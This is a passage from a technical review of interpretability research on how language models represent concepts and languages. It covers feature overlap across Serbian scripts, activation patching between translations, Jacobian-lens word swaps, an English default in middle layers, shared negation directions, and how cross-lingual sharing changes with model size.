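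For some languages, the low overlap may partly reflect the models' failure to understand the rewritten text. To check this, the researchers had the models translate the text into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 on rewritten Russian, compared with 0.75 on Cyrillic, so it understood most of the Russian. But its score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese.

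Serbian provides a fairer comparison, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed mapping converts one into the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts through five Gemma 3 models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Karne counted all the sparse-autoencoder features active at the last token of each sentence and used the same overlap measure.

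The same sentence in the two scripts had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing its script gave about 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the wording did. The results depended heavily on model size. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.50 for the same sentence and about 0.42 for unrelated ones. In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21.

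The two studies count different features, so their seemingly conflicting results could both come from the same model. Verma and colleagues selected units that favour particular languages, which excludes any feature that responds equally to a concept in all of them. Karne counted every active feature. Suppose a sentence activates the same 60 features for its meaning in either script, plus 20 Latin-only features when written in Latin letters and 20 Cyrillic-only features when written in Cyrillic. By Karne's count, the two versions share 60 of 100 features, an overlap of 0.60. Among the 40 script-specific features, the overlap is zero.

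This explains most of the difference in the figures, but it doesn't show whether models also have features for a language regardless of script. Verma and colleagues found few, but their rewritten text is in a form that is rare in training data, whereas Serbian naturally occurs in both scripts. In Karne's data, unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts shared more features than unrelated Serbian and English sentences did (0.28 compared with 0.19), which hints at some features for Serbian itself. Applying Verma and colleagues' selection method to Serbian would test this more directly.

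Verma and colleagues also tested what script-bound neurons do by taking those selected for Hindi in Devanagari but not for rewritten Hindi, and replacing their activations with average values from English text. In Llama-3-8B, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 7.7 times its normal level. Llama-3.2-1B often switched from Hindi to English, which suggests that script-bound neurons help keep a model writing in the right language. Making the same replacement in neurons selected for both forms of Hindi changed perplexity by only about 5% in the two Llama models, but more than doubled it in Gemma-2-2B.

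### Labels that hold in English but fail in Serbian

A feature that responds to the same content in several languages may respond less reliably in some of them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. Karne first changed one property of the text at a time and measured how much the active features changed, averaging over all the model's layers.

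| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All three, and meaning | Unrelated English and Russian sentences | 0.13 |

Script again made the least difference. When only the meaning stayed the same, the overlap was still three times that of unrelated sentences and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

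Karne then examined the labels that researchers use to interpret features. Because a model has too many features for people to label, another language model usually writes the labels, such as "diseases and conditions". Karne selected features that had labels about content and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which a selected feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

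| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The label does not indicate this gap.

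The selection method favours English and Russian because every chosen feature had already responded to a version of the sentence in each language. The measured gap between those languages and Serbian is therefore probably too large. But the method favours neither Serbian script, and in layer 53 the miss rate was still 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages, and Serbian speakers online are thought to use Latin letters more than twice as often as Cyrillic. When a feature fails to activate, the model may still represent the concept through a more general feature.

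These results show that language independence is a matter of degree. A feature can count as language-independent because it responds to the same concept in English and Russian, yet fail to respond to a third of the equivalent sentences in Cyrillic Serbian.

### A concept and a language marker in the same state

A state can represent a concept in some directions and a language in others. In the constructed example with a fourth component for the language of the prompt, the first component of the state (2, 0, 0, 3) represents the concept of a flower and the fourth marks the language as Chinese. A feature that reads the first component will respond to flowers in every language, and a classifier that reads the fourth will identify the language perfectly. Finding a feature that works across languages is therefore not evidence that the state lacks information about the language, and finding that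 information is not evidence against shared features.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found a structure like this in XLM-R, an earlier model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they calculated the average state and the main directions in which states varied around it. The averages differed, but the directions of variation were much the same. In the later middle layers, the typical difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. To a first approximation, then,

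state = average for the language + variation shared across languages.

If this is right, replacing one language's average with another's should change the language of the model's predictions and nothing else. Chang and colleagues added the difference between two languages' averages to the model's states, and set the states to the new language's average along any directions that language did not use. The share of predicted tokens in the new language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%. They also found directions, shared across languages, that encoded a token's position and part of speech. These properties are simpler than the concepts in the antonym circuit, and the experiment did not test whether the new predictions kept the original meaning.

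Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested more directly whether a model needs the marker while it works on a problem. They found the directions in which average states differed between languages, then subtracted each state's components in those directions in the middle layers. They restored the components in the upper layers so that the model could still answer in the right language. Average accuracy on mathematical word problems in 11 languages rose for all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The gains are small, but accuracy should have fallen if the models had needed these components to reason in each language.

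As the researchers removed more of the language components, the models answered more often in English, whatever the language of the question. In Qwen 2.5, a model trained mainly on Chinese and English, even the states for Chinese prompts moved towards the English ones. The same result can occur without an English pivot. In the constructed example, removing the Chinese component from the state (2, 0, 1) leaves (2, 0, 0), which reads as "flower" although it contains no English.

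## Experiments that change the concept or the language inside the model

If a model represents a concept and a language in separate directions, researchers should be able to change either one without affecting the other. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku did this with features from a learned dictionary. Other researchers have copied whole states from one prompt to another or edited a state along a chosen direction, neither of which requires a dictionary. Unlike a probe, these interventions can show which parts of a state the model uses.

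### Moving a state from one translation to another

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, a source and a target. They copy the state at one position and layer of the source run, write it over the state at the corresponding position and layer of the target run, and let the model finish:

*h*(target, layer *j*) ← *h*(source, layer *j*).

Any change in the answer must come from the copied state.

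Dumas and colleagues applied this method to the smallest Llama 2, using the same kind of word-translation prompts as Wendler and colleagues. In one pair, the source prompt asks for an Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for a Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Because the prompts differ in concept, input language and output language, the answer shows which prompt its concept and language came from. For each of 200 prompt pairs, they copied the state at the last token, where the model predicts the start of the answer, one layer at a time. To avoid missing correct answers, they accepted any translation in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

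| Layer of the copied state | Usual answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Target | Target |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | Target | Source |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | Source | Source |

The middle row shows that by layer 12, the last position of the source run already contains the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. Copying this state therefore switches the target run to Italian, while the remaining layers still take the concept from the French word for "lemon". A state copied a few layers later also carries the concept of a book.

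To change the concept and keep the language, the researchers instead patched the last token of the word to translate, replacing its state at one layer and every layer after it. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book" as long as the replacement began no later than about layer 15. Replacements that began later had no effect because the last position in the prompt already held the concept.

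In this task, then, the model determines the output language before the concept. This order may differ in other tasks. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work by Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

### A concept averaged over five languages

Two kinds of model could produce these results. One represents the concept and the language separately, and needs only one set of components for each output language. The other has only language-bound concepts, such as book-in-German, and translates them with a separate set of components for each ordered pair of languages. If a researcher patches a German word into a French-to-Chinese prompt, this second model could switch to its German-to-Chinese components and still give the right answer. For a hundred languages, it would need 9,900 sets of components. Translation engineers considered an interlingua because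 they faced the same problem.

Dumas and colleagues designed a test on which the two models should differ. They wrote five source prompts for the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as the output languages. They averaged the five states at the word to translate, then patched the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt.

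If each state is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*, the average is

*c* + (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + *l*₃ + *l*₄ + *l*₅) / 5.

A shared concept keeps its full strength in the average, while the language parts partly cancel. For example, if the five language parts each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length 1/√5, or about 0.45. But if the model had five unrelated vectors for "book", the average would contain each at a fifth of its strength, and five sets of translation components would interfere with one another, so the Chinese answers should get worse.

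The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with an average of states from several languages than with a state from a single language. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out differences between prompts. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. One plausible reason is that words in different languages have different additional meanings. German *Schloss* can mean a castle or a lock, whereas Spanish *castillo* means a castle, so an average would favour the meaning they share. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including the largest Llama 2 and the more multilingual Aya-23.

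The test has a weakness. Chinese was both the language of the answer and one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from a state that could already contain the right word. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model to write a dictionary-style definition of a word and replaced the word's state with an average over other languages. For definitions in English and in French, none of the averaged prompts used the language of the definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to BabelNet's as those the model wrote from ordinary prompts, or closer.

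These results are hard to reconcile with separate processing for each language. If the model processed French words with components that work only on French words, it should not be able to use a mixture of five other languages in place of a French word.

The average is much weaker evidence on whether the model uses English as a pivot. No prompt in the translation test contained English, but a model that converted every input word to the English "book" would still have "book" in all five states. Averaging would preserve that word as well as it would a concept, since *c* in the formula can stand for either. The experiment therefore shows that the states share something, but not whether it is a concept or an English word.

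A better test would use separate words for meanings that English expresses with one word, such as the two meanings of Weaver's "fast". Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they used only very simple concepts. They did not try words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, for which English has no single word.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Activation patching replaces an entire state. To replace just one concept, researchers need a direction that represents it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, obtains such directions with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), the probe that found "big" beside 大.

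The logit lens treats a middle-layer state as if the remaining layers would add nothing. The J-lens instead estimates what those layers usually do to it. Suppose that a researcher changes the state *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* very slightly, then measures the resulting change in the final layer at the same position or a later one, *t*′. The matrix of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

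J_ℓ = average over prompts, *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t* of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

They then insert this matrix into the formula for the logit lens:

lens(*h*) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ *h*)).

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers but differ more in earlier ones, where a direction may not yet mean what it will mean at the output.

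The average also covers later positions, so the J-lens can detect a word that the model is not about to say but may say or use later. Averaging over many prompts matters too, because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a state's general tendency to produce a word with that prompt's particular use of the word.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was a statement about what "the animal that spins webs" has. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared among the top words only after layer 26, while with the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24.

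The J-lens, like the logit lens, can return only tokens, so it has no output for a language-independent concept. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

The method also provides a direction for each token, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. To swap one word for another, the researchers take the directions v₁ and v₂ for the two words and find the combination of them that best fits the state. The amounts of the two directions in that combination are the coordinates c₁ and c₂. They exchange the two coordinates and leave the rest of the state alone. Written out, the swap is

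*h*(new) = *h* + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁).

It therefore moves the state along the difference between the two word directions, and anything the two directions have in common drops out.

The researchers tested the swap on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model has to identify the spider first. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, these swaps made the predicted answer the most likely one in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

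### From 大 to 长

The researchers made the same kind of change while Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the Chinese question about the opposite of 小, swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The word "Chinese" also appeared in the J-lens readings. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English in its intermediate layers and separately represents the language it should translate into.

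The swap shows that the directions labelled "big" and "long" affect the Chinese answer, which reading them alone could not show. It does not establish whether those directions represent English words, and it covers only one prompt.

The constructed example shows why the result is ambiguous. Suppose that each vector has four components, for being big, being long, English and Chinese:

- "big" = (1.2, 0, 0.3, 0)
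- "long" = (0, 1.2, 0.3, 0)
- 大 = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- 长 = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The state (2, 0, 0, 1) represents something big and an instruction to answer in Chinese, with no English. 大 scores 3.0 and "big" scores 2.4, so the model answers 大. Suppose we swap "big" with "long". Their directions differ by (−1.2, 1.2, 0, 0), because the English components cancel, and their coordinates differ by about 1.67, so the new state is (0, 2, 0, 1). 长 now scores 3.0, "long" scores 2.4 and 大 only 1.0, so the model answers 长. Swapping the English words changed the Chinese answer even though the state never contained any English. Swapping 大 with 长 would have produced the same state.

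Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, repeated some of the experiments on an open model and raised a similar objection to the multilingual results. Nanda expects the directions for a word and its translation to overlap substantially and to differ mainly by a vector for the language. Nanda also suspects that English tokens have slightly longer vectors because they are more common. Their scores would then vary more, and English words would reach the top of the list more often. Despite these doubts, Nanda thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that the model represents things in English by default, and guesses that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

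If the English vectors have larger norms, this could explain why "big" outranks 大, but not why the swap changed the answer to 长. If the vector for "big" were 50% longer, its score on the same state would be 50% higher. But if both English vectors were 50% longer, their coordinates would shrink by the same factor, and the swap would produce the same new state. The overlap between languages could explain the changed answer, as the constructed example shows.

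One could control for the norms of the token vectors by ranking tokens by the angle between their vectors and the hidden state, or by comparing each token's score with its usual score on unrelated text. If English words still ranked first, their norms could not be the reason.

The overlap needs a different control. Researchers could calculate the difference between the directions for "long" and "big" separately in English and in many other languages. The part these differences share would be the best available estimate of a language-independent direction, and the rest of each difference would be specific to its language. They could then move the model's state the same distance along each part separately. If the model computes with English words, moving the state along the English-specific part should change the Chinese answer, but moving it along the French-specific part should not. If the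 model computes with concepts, the shared part should cause nearly all of the change, even when researchers estimate it without English.

Anthropic's researchers ran a related control on their questions with intermediate steps, to test whether the direction for "spider" changed the answer only because it contained some of the direction for "8". If so, swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer should have taken effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier. The same comparison for "big" and 大 could show whether the English directions work only because they contain some of the Chinese answer. However, an earlier effect would not distinguish an English pivot from an interlingua, since a language-independent concept would also come before the Chinese word.

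### Naming a language and writing in it

Another experiment in the same paper separates two uses of a language. The researchers gave Claude short passages without stating what language they were in, each followed by a question. They then swapped the name of the passage's language for another language's name, but only at the question's tokens. In the example they describe in detail, the passage was in Spanish and they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

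| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | *Hola* | *Bonjour* |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into it | Yes | Yes |

Over eight passages, answers about the language changed on essentially every trial. Continuation and the detection of an inserted sentence hardly changed.

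The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in every task. Finding a word in a hidden state therefore does not show that the model is using it for the task. The model could use a direction tied to the word "Spanish" to name the language and use something else to write in it, such as the language components that Chang and colleagues found in XLM-R.

The researchers left the passage itself unchanged, so the model could still have picked up the language of its continuation from the passage. But the passage was equally available when the model had to name an author, and then the swap did change the answer.

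The same distinction limits what the change from 大 to 长 can show. The question about 小 requires the model to find an answer and then express it, which is more like naming an author than continuing a text. Even if the model used English words to produce that answer, it might not use them when it continues a Chinese paragraph.

Translation seems to depend on directions tied to words. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and judge whether sentences were grammatical almost as well as before, but its translations became much worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The removed directions could belong to words of any language, so the result is not evidence that translation depends on English in particular. Removing only the English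 directions, and separately only those of another language, would test more directly whether the model translates through a pivot language.

### An English default before the content

One-word answers don't show how a model translates a whole sentence. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) patched states between sentence translations to find out when the language and the content of a translation become available. They mainly studied Gemma 3 4B.

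For each test they took one sentence that the model translated well between one pair of languages and badly between another. It might succeed from Hindi into English, for example, and fail from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, a layer at a time. A better result could come from the content of the copied state or just from a general signal such as "write in English", so they compared four versions of the patch:

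- the state from the same sentence in the successful run
- the state from a different sentence
- the average state over all the successful runs
- the failing state plus the average difference between successful and failing runs.

Only the first contains the content of the particular sentence.

When the successful run was a translation into English, the output switched to English between layers 15 and 16 in all four versions. The researchers scored the output against an English reference translation using chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. With the right sentence, a patch at layer 15 raised the score by 8.0 points over the unpatched output, and a patch at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. With a different sentence, the gains were 7.8 and 28.5 points. The state at layer 16 therefore supplied a signal to write in English but no information about the sentence.

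The content appeared one layer later. In tests where both runs had the same output language, a state from the matching sentence improved the translation by 1.79 points at layer 17, while a state from a different sentence worsened it by 2.35 points. The same pattern appeared in a multiple-choice reading test, on questions the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With a state from the matching question, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from another question, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

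States from translations into most other languages, such as Russian, Hindi and Chinese, usually changed the output language only from about layers 22 to 24, much later than for English, and often failed to change it at all. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The exceptions were languages written in Latin script with plenty of training data, for which the switch happened at about the same layers as for English.

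Logit lens readings fit this order. When the model translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. When it translated into Nynorsk, English function words such as articles and prepositions reached 47% at layer 22 before falling to 3%. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle-layer signal is a default toward English and other well-resourced Latin-script languages, and that the model's output shifts to the target language only later.

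The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English was gradual, and the right sentence already had a slight advantage at layer 13, so the first two stages are less distinct.

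The choice of language and task may explain why these results differ from those of Dumas and colleagues, who could change the output language to Italian before the concept was in place. Italian is a well-resourced language in Latin script, and Qian and Scherrer found that such languages switch early. Dumas and colleagues also required only a single word, after five single-word examples, while the other task requires a whole sentence.

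An English default could also explain the English words that the logit lens returns. If the state already contains a signal for English before the concept is added, the logit lens will decode any concept as an English word. In the original example with "flower" and 花, the state would be (2, 1, 0), where the English component has the same value for every concept. That component is only a provisional choice of output language, which later layers can replace with Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that Haiku writes in English unless other features intervene.

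The default does not rule out a pivot, because the content that arrives at layer 17 could still be in the form of English words. The comparison with other sentences shows when content becomes available but not what form it takes. The experiment does show that a signal for English can exist separately from the content, so English readings alone are not evidence that the model has translated the sentence into English.

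Qian and Scherrer also looked for the English default in sparse autoencoders. In the tests where English was the successful target, patching in whole states or their averages put 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English. Adding or removing the features they had identified with the languages left the figure at 0–5%, about the same as with no intervention. So if Chinese answers survived the proposed test of disabling English-only features, the model might still be using an English signal that the autoencoders had failed to capture.

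The experiments cover only the last position of the prompt, so when a patch fails there, the model may still carry the signal at other positions. The researchers chose the failing runs because the model translated badly into their target languages, so these runs may also have been unusually easy to switch to English.

### Pushing a model towards English and away from it

If a model defaults to English, it should be easier to push into English than out of it. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested this in seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters.

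For each pair of languages, Srivastav collected the models' states for thousands of sentences and their translations. Srivastav then found the main directions in which the states varied, chose the one that best separated the two languages, and added a multiple of it to the states while the model was writing. In a small Qwen model that was writing English, adding the direction towards Chinese at one layer made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. Adding a random direction of the same size made only 2.7% of them Chinese, so the change did not come from disturbing the model in general.

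Srivastav steered at many layers and strengths, then counted the outputs that were in the intended language and not highly repetitive. Steering towards English succeeded more often than steering away from it in all six models tested this way with Chinese and in both models tested with Spanish. The gap was largest in Qwen3.5 9B, with success rates of 82.5% towards English and 6.6% towards Chinese, and much smaller in Gemma 4 12B, at 34.5% and 20.9%. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish, so the asymmetry seems to be specific to English.

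Removing the language direction can have a similar result. When Srivastav removed it at the last layer of the small Qwen model, the share of Chinese characters in output that would otherwise have been in Chinese fell from 89% to about 18%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. Removing it in the early and middle layers had little effect. The layers where steering worked best varied between models and language pairs.

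Changing the language did not always preserve the content. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made the small Qwen model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from answers in an unusable format, and 92.5% of the usable answers were correct. With strong steering, the model wrote Chinese every time but gave no usable answers. Within limits, researchers can change the language while leaving most of the reasoning intact, which is consistent with the model representing language and content separately.

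### A shared direction for "not"

Negation is a useful concept to test because every language has it, but languages express it very differently. English puts "not" after the auxiliary verb, French surrounds the verb with *ne* and *pas*, and Vietnamese and Chinese put a single word before the verb. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models represent negation the same way in these four languages.

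The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they used the average difference between the model's states for the negative and positive sentences as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the states of a source sentence should make the translation negative, and subtracting it should make the translation positive. They counted a change as successful only if the translation was also in the right language, was not repetitive and kept the rest of its content.

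The English direction worked in all four languages. Depending on the model and language, it added negation in 48–100% of cases and removed it in 77–99%. Directions from the other languages also transferred, with average success rates of about 80–95% in each model. Random directions typically failed. The directions from different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82, so they overlapped considerably but were not identical. A direction from any of the four languages could usually add or remove negation, whereas Schut and colleagues had found that English directions were best for steering a model's topic.

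In each of three models, the researchers also found a single sparse-autoencoder feature that could add or remove negation, which they selected using English alone. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, the feature worked at least 91% of the time in all four languages, and at least 86.9% of the time in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to select it. The feature in Llama 3.1 8B was less reliable, especially in Vietnamese.

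The directions seem to represent more than the word "not". The models sometimes translated a negative Chinese phrase with an English word that is negative in itself, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 such cases, for example by turning "unwilling" into "want". The researchers did not test this kind of negation systematically and studied it only in translation.

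Their evidence against separate processing is strong, since a direction derived from Vietnamese sentences could hardly remove a Chinese negation if the model's processing of the two languages had nothing in common. But their main experiments all involved translating into or out of English. A model might convert sentences to English only when the task involves English, and the shared direction could then depend on that conversion. Repeating the experiment on translations from Vietnamese into Chinese would rule this out, but the model might still convert sentences to English during those translations too.

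## How sharing changes with model size and training data

Language models are ordinarily trained only to predict the next token, mostly from texts that are not translations of one another. This training doesn't explicitly require a model to represent a French sentence and its English translation alike, but models still develop features that are shared between languages. A common explanation is that a model lacks the capacity to learn everything separately in each language. If so, larger models should share less between languages. Studies of models of different sizes seem to have conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

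### The capacity argument

Suppose a model learns *L* languages. It needs *w* parameters for the words and grammar of each language and *k* parameters for knowledge that is the same in all of them, such as what an earthquake does to a city. Storing everything separately for each language takes *L*(*w* + *k*) parameters. Storing the common knowledge once takes *Lw* + *k*, which saves (*L* − 1)*k*. With five languages, *w* = 1 billion and *k* = 4 billion, separate storage takes 25 billion parameters and shared storage takes 9 billion. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore has room only for shared storage, while one with 30 billion has room for either.

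Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, predict that a model will begin with separate representations of "house", *casa* and *Haus*, and merge them once it can no longer memorise everything.

An older explanation was that languages share features because they share tokens, such as names and numbers. Three experiments from 2020 tested this on BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, Karthikeyan K and colleagues replaced every character of English text with one that no real language used, then trained a model on this "fake English" and a real language. The two shared almost no tokens, yet skills the model learned in one still carried over to the other. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama trained a model on English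 alone, then froze its layers and learned only new token vectors for a second language. The frozen layers worked for that language too. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze found that models with more parameters than they needed became less multilingual, as the capacity argument predicts.

Models may also share features for reasons other than a shortage of space. A model trained on little Arabic can predict Arabic text better if it can use what it learned from English, however many parameters it has. Languages also describe the same world, which may be enough to make their representations similar. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned a single language from unrelated text. The geometry of their states could still be aligned, and the match improved with more data,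 larger models and more closely related languages. These models have no parameters in common, so competition for space cannot explain the similarity.

Two sets of vectors can have similar geometry without sharing features. If one model's vectors were an exact copy of another's, rotated by 90 degrees, researchers could align the two perfectly even though no direction represented the same thing in both. A single multilingual model could in principle also represent its languages with rotated copies of the same vectors, but the capacity argument is a reason to expect it to use the same directions instead.

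### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

The best-known result on model size goes against the simple prediction. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also measured how much the active features overlap between translations of the same text, both in Haiku and in a smaller model. They divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

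An invented example shows how the measure works. An entry in quotation marks or Chinese characters stands for a feature that responds only to that word. Every other entry stands for a feature that responds to the named subject in any language.

| Text | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| English paragraph about an earthquake | earthquake, city, damage, full stop, English text | "earthquake", "city", damage, full stop, English text |
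| Its Chinese translation | earthquake, city, damage, full stop, Chinese text | 地震, 城市, damage, full stop, Chinese text |
| Chinese paragraph about soup | soup, salt, heat, full stop, Chinese text | 汤, 盐, heat, full stop, Chinese text |

In the larger model, the English paragraph and its translation share four of six features, or 67%. In the smaller model, they share two of eight, or 25%. The baseline for overlap unrelated to meaning is 11% in both models, because the English paragraph and the one about soup share only one feature of nine, the one for the full stop.

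In the real models, overlap was highest in the middle layers. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the increase was especially notable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. The languages in these pairs don't share an alphabet, so identical spellings are unlikely to explain the increase. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

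Both the paper and the summary describe this as an increase with scale, but two models cannot establish a trend. The same results could come from a steady rise, a rise that later reverses, or something other than size, such as a different mix of training languages. The measured overlap also depends on the feature dictionaries. If the larger model's dictionary had missed the features for English text and Chinese text, the overlap in the example would be four out of four, or 100%, even though the model itself had not changed. The comparison does show that a larger model need not have less sharing than a smaller one.

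Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how many features they share across languages. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small open models solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it had solved in all six languages, and trained sparse autoencoders with exactly 128 features active at a time. They then counted how many of the 128 active features two languages shared on the same problem.

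| Model | Parameters | Features shared between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion and 4 billion | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 87–96% |

The two Qwen models followed nearly the same curve, although one has more than twice as many parameters as the other. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale. Training data could matter just as much as architecture, since the four model families differ in both.

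The extreme figures should be treated with some caution. The researchers compared tokens at the same distance from the end of each solution, where the solutions in two languages may have reached different words. An overlap of about 90% there suggests that many of Gemma's features stay active throughout a solution, whatever the current word. Llama solved only 60 problems in all six languages, compared with 202 for the larger Qwen model, so its autoencoders had much less training data.

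Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether features that look shared have the same function in each language. They trained a second set of autoencoders with a penalty that pushed solutions to the same problem towards the same features. This increased the overlap between languages at nearly every layer of every model. They then swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. In Gemma, the swaps changed the prediction more per feature with the new autoencoders at all 16 layers tested. Higher overlap between two languages is therefore not enough to show that the model can use their features interchangeably.

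### Overlap in longer texts

Anthropic researchers Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) later reported in *Circuits Updates* that the company's measure of overlap between translations rises as the text samples get longer. They considered two explanations. The measure might be picking up activity unrelated to meaning, or the model might represent the meaning more fully as it processes more text, and do so similarly in each language.

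Some simple arithmetic shows why the first explanation was a serious worry. Suppose that every feature has a 1% chance of becoming active at each token, for no meaningful reason. The chance that it becomes active somewhere in a text of *n* tokens is

*q* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For two unrelated texts, the expected overlap is about *q* / (2 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that a given feature is active at least once in a text. With 10 tokens, *q* is 0.096 and the overlap is 5%; with 100 tokens, they rise to 0.63 and 46%. Long texts would therefore look very similar even if the features responded to nothing in particular.

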